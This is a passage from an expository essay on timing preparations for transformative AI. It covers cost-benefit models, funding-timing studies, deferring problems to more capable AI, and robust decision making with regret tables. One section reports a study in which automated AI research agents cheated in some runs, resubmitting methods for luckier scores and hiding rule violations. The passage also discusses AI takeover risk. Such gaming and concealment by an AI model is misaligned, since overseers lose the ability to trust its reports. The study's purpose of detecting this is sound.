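*p*(*c* + 100 − *qb*) = 0.2 × (110 − 60*q*) = 22 − 12*q*.

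Acting now is better when the first cost is lower than the second:

*c* + *p*(100 − *b*) < *p*(*c* + 100 − *qb*).

Both sides contain 100*p*, which cancels. Collecting the remaining terms gives

*c*(1 − *p*) < *p* × *b* × (1 − *q*).

The left side is the money the government wastes, on average, by preparing for a transition that never comes, and the right side is the protection it loses, on average, by preparing late. With these numbers the condition becomes 8 < 12(1 − *q*), so acting now is better when *q* is below one third. If late preparation is still half as effective as early preparation, the government should wait.

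The condition no longer includes the total loss of 100. Whether to prepare early depends on how much of the harm preparation would avoid and how much of that benefit a delay would destroy. The severity of the transition, however great, is not enough reason by itself to prepare early.

The formula assumes that the government would still want to prepare after the warning. If *q* is below one sixth, late preparation avoids less than 10 and isn't worth its price, so waiting comes to the same thing as never preparing. The government should then act now if the preparation is worthwhile at all, which means that *p* × *b* has to be greater than *c*. Allowing for this, the answer changes with the probability as follows:

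| Probability of the transition | Acting now is better when late preparation keeps less than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | never better |
| 0.2 | 33% of its effect |
| 0.3 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 98% |

If the transition has a probability of 0.1, preparing now costs 10 and avoids an average loss of 6, so it isn't worthwhile even if late preparation would be useless. If the probability is 0.5, the government should wait only if it could prepare nearly as well at the last minute. So someone who thinks the transition is unlikely and someone who thinks it's an even bet can disagree about when to act even if they agree about everything else.

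The certain warning is the least realistic part of the example. If no warning comes, a government that waits will be caught unprepared, at an expected cost of 20. Acting now costs 18, so the government should act. In general, it should act whenever *p* × *b* exceeds *c*, which here means a probability above one sixth.

A warning might also come only some of the time. Let *w* be the chance that the government gets a warning if the transition is on its way. Acting now is then better when

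*p* × *b* − *c* > *w* × *p* × (*qb* − *c*).

If the chance of a warning is one half, acting now is better whenever late preparation keeps less than half its effect, rather than less than a third. Even if late preparation works perfectly, waiting is better only when the chance of a warning is above 20 per cent.

False alarms also strengthen the case for acting early. Suppose the government always gets a warning when the transition is coming, but also gets one half the time when it isn't. Waiting then saves less money, and acting now is better as long as *q* is below two thirds. A warning also does little good if people can't recognise it. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests whose designers expected them to last for years, yet none of these events alone changed policy dramatically.

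The case for acting early is stronger when a government can recover some of its spending. In the example, if it could recover half the cost when no transition comes, perhaps by moving trained staff to other work, the left side of the original condition would fall from 8 to 4, and acting now would be better whenever *q* was below two thirds. Preparations that are useful anyway, such as backup power for hospitals, can waste so little money that there is hardly any reason to delay them.

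### Working on risks that might come early

The government in the example decides alone, but many people will work on the risks of AI over many years, and what one of them should do now depends on what the others will do later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built two simple models of this situation in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared work that helps if human-level AI comes within 20 years with work that helps if it comes in 20 to 70 years.

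The value of a little extra work on either problem is the probability that we will face the problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. Cotton-Barratt argued that each extra hour is likely to do more good on the early problem, even though almost everyone in 2015 thought late arrival more probable.

His reason is that nobody knows how hard these problems are. Suppose that making AI safe might take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years of a researcher's time, each equally likely. Increasing the total from 10 to 100 years adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same amount but takes a hundred times as much extra work. An additional year therefore achieves less when other people will have done more work by the deadline. If people will do *r* years of work in total by then, the chance that one more year makes the difference is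 proportional to 1/*r*.

If AI comes late, researchers will have had decades longer to work on the problem, and the field will probably have grown. If it comes soon, only people who are working now can help. A researcher today is thus a larger part of the total effort in the early case. She also has a clearer idea of what would be useful in it. Writing *S* for soon, *L* for later and *n* for how useful present work is, the relative value of the two kinds of work is

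*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*).

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute to estimate these ratios, along with a fourth that he needed for his second model:

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival to late arrival | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Usefulness of present work, early case to late case | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
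| Total work by the deadline, late case to early case | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work already done, late case to early case | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians of the first three factors gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, even though that problem was much less likely to arise.

This first model assumes that work done today does not affect how much others do later. The second assumes that each piece of work attracts more people, so someone who increases the total by 1 per cent today keeps it 1 per cent higher from then on. Because only proportional increases count, that 1 per cent adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline falls. The crowding of the late problem therefore no longer matters, and the comparison depends on the probabilities and on how much work people have already done. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so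 work on the late problem is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded only that the two kinds of work were of roughly similar value, with a weak suggestion that the early case deserved more attention than it was getting. The estimates can't support a much stronger conclusion, because the first model gives 0.12 when its lowest figures are combined and 153 when its highest are. He also warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the results.

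He suggested another reason people might neglect the early case. Someone who gives AI a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon and spends twenty years preparing for it will look foolish afterwards 99 times out of 100, even if her decision was good.

Early arrival looks less improbable than it did in 2015. "Soon" then meant before about 2035, and Ord now puts the median date of transformative AI at 2038, although his range is very wide. If a planner thought early and late arrival equally likely and kept the other medians, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, so both would favour the early case. But the other medians are a decade old, and many more people work on AI safety now than did then.

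### Nearsightedness, and who should aim at which date

There is a strong argument for leaving some of the work until later. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may later discover that she chose the wrong risk, or the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord says we understand a threat much better when it is close. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

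Ord still thought some work should be done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. Someone who learns a skill early has longer to use it. Growth compounds, and he thought an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, although he was least sure how much this mattered. He therefore recommended spending a decade finding the right direction and building up flexible resources, and doing most of the specific research afterwards.

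This advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Anyone who now expects a transition within a few years has much less time to start by recruiting and training people, but has a better idea of which AI systems will matter. Ord's distinction between general and specific work is still useful. Money and political influence can serve whatever purpose turns out to matter most, but research tailored to one kind of AI is less likely to be useful the further away the danger is.

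By 2026 Ord thought that governments, academics and civil society should hedge more against early arrival. He was less sure about people who already work full-time on AI risk, who he suspected might be neglecting slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. That loss is modest compared with choosing a project that was much less valuable to begin with. He grants that present work on AI safety is also more valuable because it is neglected, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

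Donors face a similar choice when they decide how quickly to spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who can spend money on safety research, spend it on influence over AI developers, or invest it for later. Additional spending brings diminishing returns, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it. They calculated what share of its capital the funder should spend each year up to 2030, depending on the median date for human-level AI and on how hard it is to make such AI safe:

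| Difficulty of safety | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 per cent a year. All nine figures in the table are higher, so on this model funders were waiting too long. The columns differ widely, though. In the bottom row, a funder who expects AI in 2030 should spend seven times as fast as one who expects it in 2050.

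They also added a "fire alarm" that warns the funder when AI is about to arrive. Somewhat unexpectedly, the alarm increased earlier spending in their model, rather than leading the funder to save more for that moment. It also made success much more likely. Being able to spend 10 per cent of the money in a final six months improved the funder's prospects by 36 per cent, and being able to spend 20 per cent in a final year improved them by 56 per cent.

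These figures depend on guesses for the model's roughly 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one. The model largely leaves out safety research that other people pay for, an omission that matters most if AI is far away. The estimate of available money also included the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed within three weeks of publication. The model assumes that unspent money always grows, but real donors have to allow for the chance that it disappears.

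Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, questions the common argument that people should concentrate on an early arrival of advanced AI because fewer people are preparing for it and the danger is greater. Its paper *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good one could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is.

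The value of work to prevent an AI takeover is the amount by which it reduces the risk, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The work is therefore worth less if people avoid a takeover but end up living under a dictatorship. Two Forethought researchers roughly estimated that a future without a takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent better if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a very sudden transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. They also rated 2035 above 2045, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045.

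On these estimates, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should aim at the 2027 world only if she could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers might manage this, because they can start at once and there would be no time to train others. Donors probably can't, since new projects need years to absorb large sums, so they should aim closer to 2035. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should perhaps think about 2045, because a takeover is less likely to ruin their work if the world has had longer to prepare.

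The numbers are weak evidence for any particular date. The researchers say they might have reached a different ranking on another day, and one of them rated the value of all three futures at less than a third of what the other did. Their more general point still holds. A donor and an engineer can agree about when AI is likely to arrive and still have good reason to prepare for different dates.

### The costs of acting too soon

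People often argue for early action on the grounds that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues describe both mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments haven't prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may respond with chaotic regulation. If governments prepare in the 2020s and the technology doesn't arrive until 2050, they have apparently just trained experts and built ways of testing AI somewhat early, and both would have been useful anyway.

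The argument works well for trained experts but much less well for restrictive rules. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated regulations that would put a start-up out of business, so premature rules may leave a few firms with more power. Barriers to publishing AI models can have the same effect. Rules may also stop people from using AI for defence, for example to find and fix weaknesses in software. Some of the damage can't be measured, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers didn't pursue.

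Sarma and colleagues add that the asymmetry argument can justify almost any amount of spending, since one can defend each further precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. As the worked example showed, the size of the catastrophe isn't enough to justify a precaution. If hidden costs raised the price of the preparation in that example from 10 to 20, it would no longer be worth buying in advance at a probability of 0.2, since it would avoid an average loss of only 12.

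Some measures would also slow AI down, and delay harms people too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it, since people alive today have only a few decades left, and the old and gravely ill have much less. He hopes superintelligence could change this. For someone who dies before a delayed cure arrives, the delay is as irreversible as any other harm. This counts against slowing AI down without a good reason, but not against training inspectors or stocking medicines, which don't delay AI.

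The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to early restrictions on different grounds. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. Such limits, they argue, become harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper, and while the limits last, society depends on a few companies and models whose failure would affect everyone.

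Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. For example, an AI model often has no way to detect that a polite email it is asked to write will be used for fraud, so it makes sense to put much of the protection into email filters and bank checks. They also want governments to gather better evidence by requiring companies to report accidents and by protecting employees who speak out. These measures are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. They think drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

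This is a good case against restrictions that are hard to reverse and rest on one forecast. It is a less convincing case for dealing with dangers as they appear, because that works only if they appear slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about how quickly the rest of society adopts AI, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before doesn't refute it. But if an AI model made it much easier to produce a dangerous virus, one group could do enormous harm before most organisations had adopted the model.

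Sarma and colleagues therefore think the right time to act depends on the danger. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a new ability is a threat only if attackers can overcome the practical obstacles to using it. But they still want governments to test models before release and plan security measures on the assumption that AI will arrive early.

One proposal is for governments to wait for evidence from the labour market before spending more on unemployment support. But legislatures need to create the support scheme before that evidence arrives, because setting up retraining places and benefits that move with workers between jobs takes years. If they start only after many people have lost their jobs, those people will go through the worst period without help.

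## Which problems can be left to more capable AI

A planner may also put off a problem because she expects more capable AI to solve it. Some people who take a singularity-scale transition seriously would defer almost everything except alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.

### The case for preparing for alignment alone

The argument for deferral runs as follows:

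1. If superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, it will take control, and anything else people have prepared will be wasted.
2. If it is aligned, it will solve the other problems better than people can now.
3. So people should work on alignment and leave the rest until later.

Suppose a committee spends five years drafting a law on the rights of conscious AI systems. If misaligned AI takes over, nobody will apply the law. If aligned AI arrives, it may understand consciousness far better than the committee did and write a better law far more quickly. Either way, the committee could have spent those years helping with alignment.

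*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this reasoning for some problems but rejects it as a general rule. One difficulty is that an AI can be aligned with a dictator, and will then be very good at solving the dictator's problems. Besides alignment, the second premise therefore requires that the people who control the AI want the other problems solved and ask for help in time.

### The wait calculation

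Space travel offers a simple model of deferral. In a 1944 science fiction story, travellers spend 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and find it full of people who left later in faster ships. Andrew Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) calculates when such travellers should leave.

If a ship leaving today would take *J* years, and the speed of ships doubles every *h* years, then a crew that waits *t* years arrives after

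total time = *t* + *J* / 2^(*t*/*h*).

Kennedy's example was Barnard's Star, six light years away. At a speed somewhat beyond present technology the journey would take 12,000 years. If speeds double every century, the totals are:

| Years of waiting | Years of travel | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 500 | 375 | 875 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 800 | 47 | 847 |

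The best time to leave is in about 638 years, close to the 635 that Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes from Kennedy. Each year of delay shortens the trip by about 0.7 per cent, which is more than a year only while the trip takes more than 144 years. Heller's *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) gives the general rule that waiting no longer brings an earlier arrival once the trip takes less than about 1.4 times the period in which speed doubles. He found that the top speed of vehicles had doubled about every 15 years since 1804. At that rate, waiting would delay arrival on any journey of less than about 22 years.

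Now suppose that a research project would take ten years at today's pace, and that AI doubles the pace of research every year. By Kennedy's formula, the team should wait 2.8 years before starting, and would finish 4.2 years from now. But the formula assumes that the team keeps the tools it starts with, as a starship's crew keeps its engines. If the team starts now and adopts better tools as they appear, it finishes in 3.0 years. On this point, the comparison with star travel makes waiting look better than it is.

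If the team takes the first year off, however, it finishes only two months later than it otherwise would. The best version of the case for deferral is that early work helps, but later work is so much faster that starting early makes little difference to the result.

The comparison fails in other ways too. Barnard's Star will still be there in 800 years, but while planners wait for better advice, someone may seize power or claim the resources of the solar system. Every ship goes where its crew steers it, whereas an AI may not pursue the aims people want it to.

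Faster ships also appear only if someone builds slower ones first. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, pointed out that if everyone waited for next year's computer, sales would collapse and the better computer would never be built. AI companies will presumably keep improving their models whatever planners do, so the objection matters less for research speed than for a government's skill in using AI, which officials can acquire only through practice.

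Kennedy himself thought it irrational to stay home for fear that later technology would make the journey pointless, because growth may slow, and then leaving earlier may be better. He also thought a sudden leap in travel technology unlikely, whereas people who defer everything to superintelligence are relying on a similar leap.

### When deferral fails

Some problems can't be left to more capable AI because they will arise before the AI that could solve them. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI may be able to disrupt public debate before anyone can use AI to govern such disruption well.

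Other problems will arrive late but can only be dealt with early. Governments are now settling norms on autonomous weapons, which may affect how many drones armies build later. Some processes also run at human speed, and superintelligent advisers might not speed them up much. A treaty can take years to negotiate, presidents and chief executives usually stay in office for years, and a minister who has never thought about AI can't learn the background in a week. The people in office when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it, and voters and company boards will have chosen them beforehand.

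Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will get superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one country has won, it no longer needs such an agreement to protect itself against losing.

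An invented example shows how the chance closes. Suppose each country values a share *x* of the world's resources at √*x*, so that the first tenth matters much more to it than the last. A country with probability *p* of winning everything will then accept any guaranteed share above *p*², and its rival will accept any share above (1 − *p*)². The range of divisions that both would accept has a width of

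1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

If the countries are evenly matched, both would accept any division that gives the first between 25 and 75 per cent. If the first is 90 per cent likely to win, it will insist on at least 81 per cent, and the range shrinks to 18 percentage points. At 99 per cent, the range is 2 points. The square root is arbitrary, but the range also shrinks towards zero as one side's victory becomes certain for any two countries that prefer a sure share to a gamble with the same average payoff.

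Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. The winner could break its promise, and by then the loser might have no way to punish it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments would be very hard to make credible, though they hope AI could help. An agreement would be worth more if it also changed who controls the chips and data centres, because the loser would have something to bargain with.

People can also influence when AI's help comes, who gets it and what it is like. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American officials working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best public AI models. A government that changes its purchasing and confidentiality rules only after a crisis begins will get AI's advice late. If only the heads of a few companies have superintelligent advisers, courts and journalists will struggle to hold them to account.

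Developers also have to decide whether an AI adviser should flatter its user. One adviser might tell a president that his foolish war plan is brilliant, while another might tell him that he has forgotten how neighbouring countries will respond. Nobody can leave this choice to superintelligent advisers, because their advice will already reflect it.

### Drug discovery, seizure of power and space law

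Drug discovery is the clearest example of a problem that can be left to more capable AI. If AI soon makes it much quicker to find promising drugs, extra searching by hand now will matter mainly in the years before then. Those years matter a great deal to people who are already ill, so this is no reason to close laboratories. But hiring more chemists to search for drugs is a poor way to prepare for the transition.

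In the later stages of drug development, doctors still have to give a new drug to patients and wait to see what happens, and regulators have to approve it. In 2020 the American regulator's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies had announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may have been because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Such a delay would do more harm if AI produced hundreds of promising drugs a year. Governments can therefore leave much of the search to AI, but they should prepare their trials and approval procedures to handle the drugs it finds.

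Preventing a small group from seizing power is much harder to leave to more capable AI. A seizure could happen before AI is able to take over alone, and citizens couldn't ask a later AI to restore democracy if the group controlled it. Safeguards are also easier to agree on now. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually all Americans might currently accept that no person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who stands to gain, those people will resist any restrictions.

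Developers can decide now how a model should respond if a president orders it to do something that may violate the constitution, and how confident it has to be before it refuses. This safeguard is limited because anyone who controls a model's training can train it not to refuse. That is a reason to have outside checks on developers as well, and those take time to set up.

Space law can only partly be left to more capable AI. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that claimed resources elsewhere in the solar system could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. Dividing those resources fairly is a hard problem, and better-informed people with superintelligent advisers would probably solve it better than we can. But they can only do so if nobody has already taken everything, so preventing that can't be left until later.

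So the early work is mostly to keep the question open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the solar system without wide international approval, at least for a time. Restrictions on claiming resources within the solar system could be designed to take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such terms easily now because hardly anyone has a stake in them. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027.

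A treaty wouldn't physically stop a country with a large technological lead, but MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a clear violation would prompt other countries to act while they still could. Negotiators could also set a bad rule early, such as letting whoever reaches an asteroid first keep it, and that precedent may last as long as a better one would have.

### What AI could already do in 2026

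AI can already do some of the alignment work that defenders of deferral reserve for people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study largely from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to correct in small AI models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

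Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could see one another's scores and code, and they kept trying for up to 48 hours.

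On each safety test, a method's score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, so an agent couldn't do well by concentrating on one test. With two tests, the geometric mean is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. A method that closed 64 per cent of one gap and 36 per cent of the other would score 48 per cent, while one that closed the first gap completely and the second not at all would score zero.

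For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and in all seven the agents' best method beat the best human method, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

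Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Monitoring also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and some hid that they had broken a rule.

The most important limit is that all ten failures already had public tests. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, because automating work is safer when researchers can measure success than when they have to rely on their own fallible judgement. Supervising an AI that is cleverer than its supervisors is a different kind of problem, and much closer to what someone would have to solve for the deferral argument to hold.

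AI agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

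The agents did all the necessary engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

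The two studies used the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that the kind of task explains much of the difference in their results. However, the agents also had different tools and instructions. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two of the study's leaders, Kapoor and Narayanan, had argued publicly that AI is a normal technology. But Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, and repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

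OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". This is the company's judgement of its own system, and the word "intern" suggests someone who works under supervision. In the October figures mentioned earlier, its agents succeeded at fewer than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which also suggests that people still have to check the work. Kirgis and colleagues give a reason for caution about such announcements. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but it didn't mention this in its 81-page document on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and risks.

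A planner can reasonably leave work to AI if it has a clear measure of success and someone watches for cheating. Writing space law or designing safeguards against a coup has no such measure. A treaty may look excellent for twenty years before anyone finds its flaw. So many of the problems people would most like to leave to AI are among those where it is hardest to tell whether the AI has done well.

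### If nobody can align superintelligence

People who are much more pessimistic about alignment have criticised MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. One critic argues that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be aligned even in principle, and puts the chance that it would take over at about 90 per cent. On this view, the paper's other challenges will probably never arise, because humans will lose control first. The critic wants governments to ban superintelligence, and complains that the paper never mentions a moratorium.

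Moorhouse has replied that even a very serious danger doesn't make all other work pointless. If AI takes over, work on other problems is wasted, so the value of that work is proportional to the chance that AI doesn't take over. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 60 per cent should value that work about 0.4 times (40/99) as much as someone who puts it at 1 per cent. At the critic's 90 per cent, the figure is about 0.1. A neglected project could still be worth doing if it was initially more than ten times as useful as the alternatives.

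The critic answers that the calculation is too generous, because if the only way to avoid a takeover is not to build superintelligence, there is no need to prepare for a world that has it. I think this would be right if the ban were permanent. But the critic would allow superintelligence once researchers can make it safe, and accepts that the other problems would matter then. Such a ban would give governments more time to prepare for them.

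The two also disagreed about a proposal in the paper to start the intelligence explosion earlier, in order to spread it over a longer period and get AI's help sooner. The critic called this reckless, since nobody knows at what point AI would begin to improve itself rapidly. Moorhouse agreed that starting earlier would be reckless if it accidentally set off rapid self-improvement or made it more likely. He also conceded that the paper should perhaps have emphasized pausing more.

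## How to plan without a forecast

Some preparations can't be left to AI, and planners have to choose among them before anyone knows how fast AI will improve. Flood engineers and military planners have faced similar choices for decades and have developed methods that don't depend on picking the most likely future. These methods are harder to use for AI, partly because AI may change much faster than sea levels do.

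### Predicting first and acting afterwards

Governments usually plan by listing the dangers, estimating how likely and how harmful each one is, and preparing for those with the highest expected harm. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) call this "predict-then-act" planning in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* and argue that most government preparation for AI follows it.

The approach suits well-recorded risks such as house fires. It works less well when records are missing or when planners prepare for too specific a version of the danger. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had the right kind of disaster in mind. But their preparations didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, which turned out to be central to COVID-19.

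The British security assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, along with any that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. It is therefore poorly suited to an AI disaster that might happen in three years, with a probability nobody can agree on.

Military planners often prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a war over Taiwan, where it is enough that the war is plausible, would matter a great deal and would need preparation. They want governments to treat forecasts of advanced AI the same way.

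They also note that a forecast can be accurate but of little use. A minister who learns that a disaster has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether inspecting AI models before release would reduce that chance to 10 per cent or leave it at 20. She needs conditional forecasts, which estimate how the chance would change if she took a particular measure.

Calling a war or an AI disaster "plausible" is itself a rough prediction, and governments have to make such predictions because they cannot prepare for everything conceivable. Planning without a forecast therefore means making a plan that does not depend entirely on a single forecast or on precise probabilities.

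### Robust decision making

In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method called robust decision making. Planners who use it begin with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The planners and the people affected agree on their aims, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. They use a computer model to work out how each option would turn out in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain factors.
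3. They pick out the futures in which the favoured plan does badly and look for what those futures have in common.
4. They change the plan to cope with those futures, and compare the cost of the change with the protection it gives.
5. They test the new plan in the same way, and stop when further changes aren't worth their cost.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, tried the method with RAND in the 2000s. Its plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall declined, climate change cut the water it could import, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency's managers could then discuss that combination, which was much easier than agreeing on a climate forecast.

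Planners consider probabilities last, when they ask whether the conditions that would make the plan fail are likely enough to justify the expense of guarding against them. People who disagree about the exact probability can often agree on the answer.

The second step is the hardest to carry out for AI. Engineers understand reservoirs well enough to simulate them, but nobody has a tested model of how governments, companies and superhuman AI would affect one another. Planners wouldn't learn much more from a thousand runs of an unreliable model than from one, but they can still use the method with rough judgements in place of a simulation.

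### A worked example of regret

An example with invented numbers shows how the method can help and how it can mislead. A government considers three futures. AI transforms the economy over decades in the slow one, over a few years in the fast one and within months in the sudden one. The government can wait. It can build general response capacity, such as trained staff and legal powers to act quickly in an emergency. Or it can write a detailed plan for the fast case. Each option would lead to these losses:

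| Option | Slow | Fast | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| General response capacity | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| Plan for the fast case | 10 | 5 | 95 |

Suppose a forecaster gives the slow future a probability of 20 per cent, the fast one 70 and the sudden one 10. The plan for the fast future then has the lowest average loss, at 15, followed by general capacity at 17.5. If the forecaster moves ten percentage points from the fast future to the sudden one, the fast plan's average loss rises to 24 and general capacity's to 22, which makes general capacity the better choice. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of these futures to within ten percentage points, so a government that relied on these averages would be choosing its plan largely by luck.

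The government can instead work out how likely the sudden future would have to be for general capacity to be the better option. If the slow future stays at 20 per cent, that threshold is about 16 per cent. Two officials who put the sudden future at 20 and 60 per cent should therefore both choose general capacity, even though they disagree strongly about AI.

An official who won't give any probabilities can compare regrets. The regret of an option in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best option in that future. If the transition is sudden, the best option loses 60 and the plan for the fast case loses 95, so the plan's regret is 35. The full table is:

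| Option | Slow | Fast | Sudden | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| General response capacity | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan for the fast case | 10 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

General capacity is the best option only if the transition is sudden, but in every scenario it comes within 10 of the best option. By this standard it is clearly the most robust choice.

Now suppose someone at the meeting suggests a fourth future, in which the government's leaders use its new powers against their political opponents. Waiting would lose 20 here, general capacity 70 and the plan for the fast case 30. General capacity does worst because it gives the leaders the broadest powers to abuse. The regrets in this future are 0, 50 and 10, so the largest regrets across all four futures become 40 for waiting, 50 for general capacity and 35 for the plan for the fast case. The plan for the fast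 case now ranks first, and general capacity drops from first to last, although none of the original numbers changed.

A plan can therefore be robust only across the futures that someone has listed. Simulating more futures doesn't solve this problem. Programmers could simulate ten thousand speeds of AI progress and find that general capacity is the best choice in every run, because they never thought to vary the government's honesty. A longer and more varied list helps, but planners can't add a possibility that has never occurred to them. Philosophers call this problem unawareness.

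Once someone has thought of the fourth future, the government can improve its plan. It might keep the general capacity but have emergency powers lapse after sixty days unless parliament renews them, and let courts review how officials use those powers. Suppose these limits slow the response slightly, so that the losses across the four futures are 8, 18, 65 and 35. The largest regret is then 15, far lower than for any of the original options. Finding such a combination usually helps more than ranking the options the government started with.

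The ranking also depends on the decision rule. If the government minimized its largest possible loss instead of its largest regret, it would choose general capacity over the other two original options even with the fourth future included, because the worst loss is 70 for general capacity and 100 and 95 for the others.

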